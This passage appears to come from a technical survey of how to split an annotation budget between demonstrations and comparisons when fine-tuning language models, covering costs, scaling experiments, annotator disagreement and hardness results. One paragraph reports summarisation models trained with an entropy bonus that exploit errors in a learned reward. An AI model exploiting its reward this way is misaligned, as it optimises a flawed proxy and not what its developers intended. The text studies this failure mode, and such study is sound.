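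The rough calculation in the section on trial and error gave H⁴S²A/(Nε²) episodes, which divides *a* by H²SA, or 1,000 here. Combining the two is then the cheapest plan whenever a demonstration costs between 16 and 250,000 times as much as an episode. Real prices may well fall in that range. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost of training at 0.00002 to 0.0003 dollars per example for models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the cost of human annotation at 0.50 to 1 dollar per example. If an episode costs about as much as a training example, a demonstration costs roughly 1,700 to 50,000 times as much. The best plan therefore depends on the unresolved powers of H and S.

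The reward-range factor ζ affects the choice of annotators. At ε = 0.1, the pipeline theorem requires ζSA/ε comparisons, or 60,000 in the running example. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites a price of 0.67 dollars per human comparison, so these would cost about 40,000 dollars. The published proof supports only ζ², which raises the requirement to 9 million comparisons and the cost to about 6 million dollars. If ζ turned out to be unnecessary, 400 comparisons would be enough, at a cost of 268 dollars. A developer facing a cost of 6 million dollars would probably use a language model as the annotator. Raghavendra and colleagues paid about 0.0011 dollars per comparison for labels from GPT-4o, and at that price 9 million comparisons would cost about 10,000 dollars.

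Coverage determines whether it is worth collecting comparisons in several rounds. In the earlier example with C = 10,000, comparing only the reference policy's replies took at least a million comparisons, while using fresh replies in each round took about 46,000. At 0.67 dollars per comparison, the difference is about 640,000 dollars, which would pay for a lot of the extra work of organising several rounds.

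Logarithms matter much less. A developer who buys the demonstrations first and overestimates *a* by a factor of L buys √L times too many, which makes the total cost (√L + 1/√L)/2 times the minimum. That is 1.7 times the minimum for L = 10, a plausible size for a neglected logarithm, and 16 times for L = 1,000, the size of the gap above. Most of the competing guarantees also contain logarithms, which partly cancel when a developer compares plans.

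### What experiments with language models have measured

Raghavendra and colleagues ran more than a thousand fine-tuning experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Each experiment used between 100 and 20,000 examples, and they varied the share of demonstrations from none to all. The other examples were comparisons, on which they trained the models with DPO or a similar method. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics.

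Demonstrations alone worked best with fewer than 1,000 examples, and above that the best mixture contained a growing share of comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples, a quarter of them demonstrations, did as well as 20,000 examples, three quarters of them demonstrations. In the pipeline theorem, the ratio of demonstrations to comparisons is fixed, since both amounts grow as 1/ε. The experiments don't contradict the theorem, because it shows only that these amounts are enough and because DPO omits its practice stage, but they suggest that its ratio is a poor guide to the best mixture.

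Training on comparisons alone worked badly in mathematics. The untrained model often answered with a single word or phrase, while the preferred answers contained step-by-step reasoning. Spending less than a tenth of the budget on demonstrations before training on comparisons improved results by 15 to 20 per cent. Poor coverage would explain this, because a reference policy that almost never reasons in steps is a bad starting point for learning to do so. A weaker KL penalty also helped slightly, as one would expect if the reference policy was the problem.

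The exact mixture of demonstrations and comparisons seems to matter little once the budget is large enough. Wang, Verma and colleagues tested five splits on models with up to 14 billion parameters, using up to 15,000 examples. They left budgets below 5,000 examples out of the main analysis because the results were erratic. For DPO on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the splits that scored within 10 per cent of the best covered 55 to 75 per cent of the possible range on most tasks. A method that generates new replies during training showed a similar pattern, with slightly larger fluctuations. On the mathematics task, the range of good splits generally widened when demonstrations cost up to ten times as much as comparisons.

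Under the budget formula, too, spending a quarter or three quarters of a fixed budget on demonstrations raises the guaranteed error by only 15 per cent compared with the best split. But a test score also includes what the model could do before training. If the best split raises a score from 50 to 60, a split that reaches only 54 is within 10 per cent of the best score but has achieved only 40 per cent of the improvement.

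For developers, the most useful result is that good splits carry over from small models to large ones. Wang, Verma and colleagues suggest testing five splits on the smallest model of a family and choosing the middle of the range that works well. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, this split also worked well for the larger model in 97 per cent of their tests.

### Do the measurements test the predicted rates?

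*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) covers the widest range of dataset sizes, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A reward model with 70 billion parameters labeled the comparisons in place of human annotators. The researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on these labels and picked the reply with the highest learned reward from up to 8,192 candidates. They measured how much better the chosen replies were according to the large model.

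The improvement grew roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In the main experiment, this curve had an R² of 0.992 (1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. The first two are too close to tell apart in that experiment, but √(log M) fitted significantly better for the larger models with noiseless labels. On the fitted curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about four fifths as much reward as going from 600 to 6,000, but requires fifty times as many new labels.

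Aouad and colleagues derive the curve from a simple model in which the rewards of different replies are independent draws from a normal distribution. The best of m draws lies about √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons can involve at most 2M replies, so the gain from choosing among them grows at most as √(log M). Separately, a policy whose KL divergence from the reference is D can gain at most √(2D) standard deviations. The smaller of the two limits applies, so the permitted divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by at most about 2.3 units for each tenfold increase.

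A rate of 1/ε² means that the shortfall from a fixed best policy shrinks as 1/√M, and a rate of 1/ε means that it shrinks as 1/M. All four curves that Aouad and colleagues fitted rise without limit, so none describes a shortfall that shrinks to zero. Their experiments and those of Raghavendra and colleagues show strongly diminishing returns, but neither group tests the rates in the theorems. A direct test would fix β and the source of the replies, then track the regularised loss as the number of comparisons grows.

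The theory's prediction for demonstrations would be easier to check. When a model predicts an expert's replies, its average logarithmic loss on new demonstrations exceeds the lowest possible value by the KL divergence of the expert from the model. The bound of order SAH/N therefore predicts that this excess falls as 1/N. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) fits a curve in which the loss falls towards a floor as a power of the amount of data. It estimates the power separately for each type of data, which describes how quickly returns diminish, but it does not test whether the power is 1.

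Experiments also show that equal numbers of comparisons can differ greatly in value. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), a small model learning to write sonnets did no better with 325 added comparisons built from 65 prompts than with demonstrations alone, but improved slightly with 65 comparisons on unseen prompts. The differences are too small to prove much, but they fit a larger pattern. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that results depend mainly on the quality of the preferred replies and much less on that of the rejected ones. This agrees with the theory of coverage, in which comparisons are most useful when they include replies that the best policy would give. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) treats the choice of pairs as an experimental design problem in which the aim is the best final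 policy from a fixed number of labels.

### When people don't fit the model

Guarantees for learning from comparisons usually assume that the true reward is one of the candidates the learner considers. If it isn't, more data brings the learner closer to the best candidate, but that candidate's error remains. For example, if the best candidate has an error of 0.05, spending more on comparisons cannot reduce the error to 0.01.

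The Bradley–Terry model is only a convenient assumption. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that the model can be used without claiming that human values are a single number or that choices follow a logistic curve. Liu and colleagues stress that feedback is subjective and varies between annotators, while the basic model gives everyone the same reward function.

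When annotators disagree, more votes can increase a learner's statistical confidence in the wrong answer. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer reply A to reply B with a reward gap of 2, and the other 40 per cent prefer B with a gap of 4. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry model, A wins 54 per cent of the votes, but B's average reward is 0.4 higher. Collecting more votes would only strengthen the evidence that A is better. To discover the problem, the developer would have to record who cast each vote and compare the same people's choices across other replies. The money would be better spent on collecting that data than on more anonymous labels.

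People's choices also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people a known reward function, then tried to steer their comparisons towards a particular preference model. They argue that the interventions changed how people made comparisons, not just how well they understood the reward, though they accept that the two effects may overlap. Better instructions might therefore reduce an error that extra labels would leave in place.

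Errors in the learned reward matter more when the policy moves away from the data. An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for being random, is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a uniform policy. When the reward is known, the fast-rate theorems apply equally to both. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) compares an entropy bonus, adjusted for the length of the reply, with a KL penalty towards a model trained on demonstrations. The experiments trained summarisation models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on a learned reward. Models trained with the entropy bonus often exploited errors in that reward. The 2.8-billion-parameter model never beat its starting point with the bonus, even at low learning rates, while training with the KL penalty stayed stable at a higher one. Each result comes from a single run, but distance from the data is a plausible explanation,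 since only the KL penalty keeps the policy near replies like those the annotators compared.

### Ordinary problems may need far less data

The bounds describe the hardest problems of a given size, but a developer's problem may be easier. Instance-dependent bounds, which use features of the particular problem such as the gaps between rewards, can be far smaller. In the earlier example of choosing between two replies without a penalty, a gap of 1 needed 58 comparisons, while a gap of 0.1 needed up to about 3,700.

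A developer rarely knows the gaps in advance. The penalised method partly avoids this problem because its guarantee depends on the actual divergence of the expert from the clone, which the developer can estimate. To do so, the developer sets aside some demonstrations, calculates the clone's total logarithmic loss on each, and averages the results. This average estimates the divergence if the expert is deterministic. Otherwise, it also includes the expert's own randomness, so it tends to overestimate the divergence, which is safer than underestimating it.

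In the running example with 1,000 demonstrations, the rate SAH/N gives a divergence of 0.2, while the full theorem guarantees only that it is below about 290. If the developer measures 0.05, they can make the penalty four times as strong as they would for 0.2, and a solver with the fast rate needs a quarter as many episodes. The same calculation works for a reference policy from any source, since *Demonstration-Regularized RL* doesn't require the policy to be a clone for its guarantee to hold. But a small test set can miss rare states where the clone does badly, so the estimate needs a margin for error.

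### Few samples can still require a lot of computing

Sample complexity counts data but not the computation needed to process it. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane et al., 2022) studies problems with deterministic transitions and a few actions, in which the best policy's values are linear in known features. It shows that no randomised algorithm can solve these problems in polynomial time unless NP = RP, even though polynomially many samples are enough. NP = RP would mean that every problem whose solutions are easy to check also has an efficient randomised algorithm, which most researchers think is false.

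A stronger result depends on an assumption that has since been refuted. In *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2023) proved that computing time must grow exponentially with the number of features and the horizon, assuming the randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis holds that it takes exponential time to solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of three-part conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic, two AI developers, refuted it in October 2026. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) uses no randomness, so the randomised version is false as well.

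The exponential lower bound for reinforcement learning is therefore no longer established, although the refutation doesn't supply a fast learning algorithm. Kane and Lovett's main result still stands, because it relies only on NP and RP being different. The refutation also has no immediate practical use. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

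Some methods accept a higher sample requirement to make the computation feasible, as the random-noise method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues does.

The budget also has to cover repeated experiments. At the highest training cost that Wang, Verma and colleagues report, one run on 15,000 examples costs about 4.50 dollars, a negligible amount compared with the 10,000 dollars that people would charge for 15,000 comparisons. A thousand runs to find the best settings would cost 4,500 dollars, almost half as much as the labels. If a language model supplied the labels at 0.0011 dollars each, they would cost only about 17 dollars, and the thousand runs would make up nearly the whole bill.
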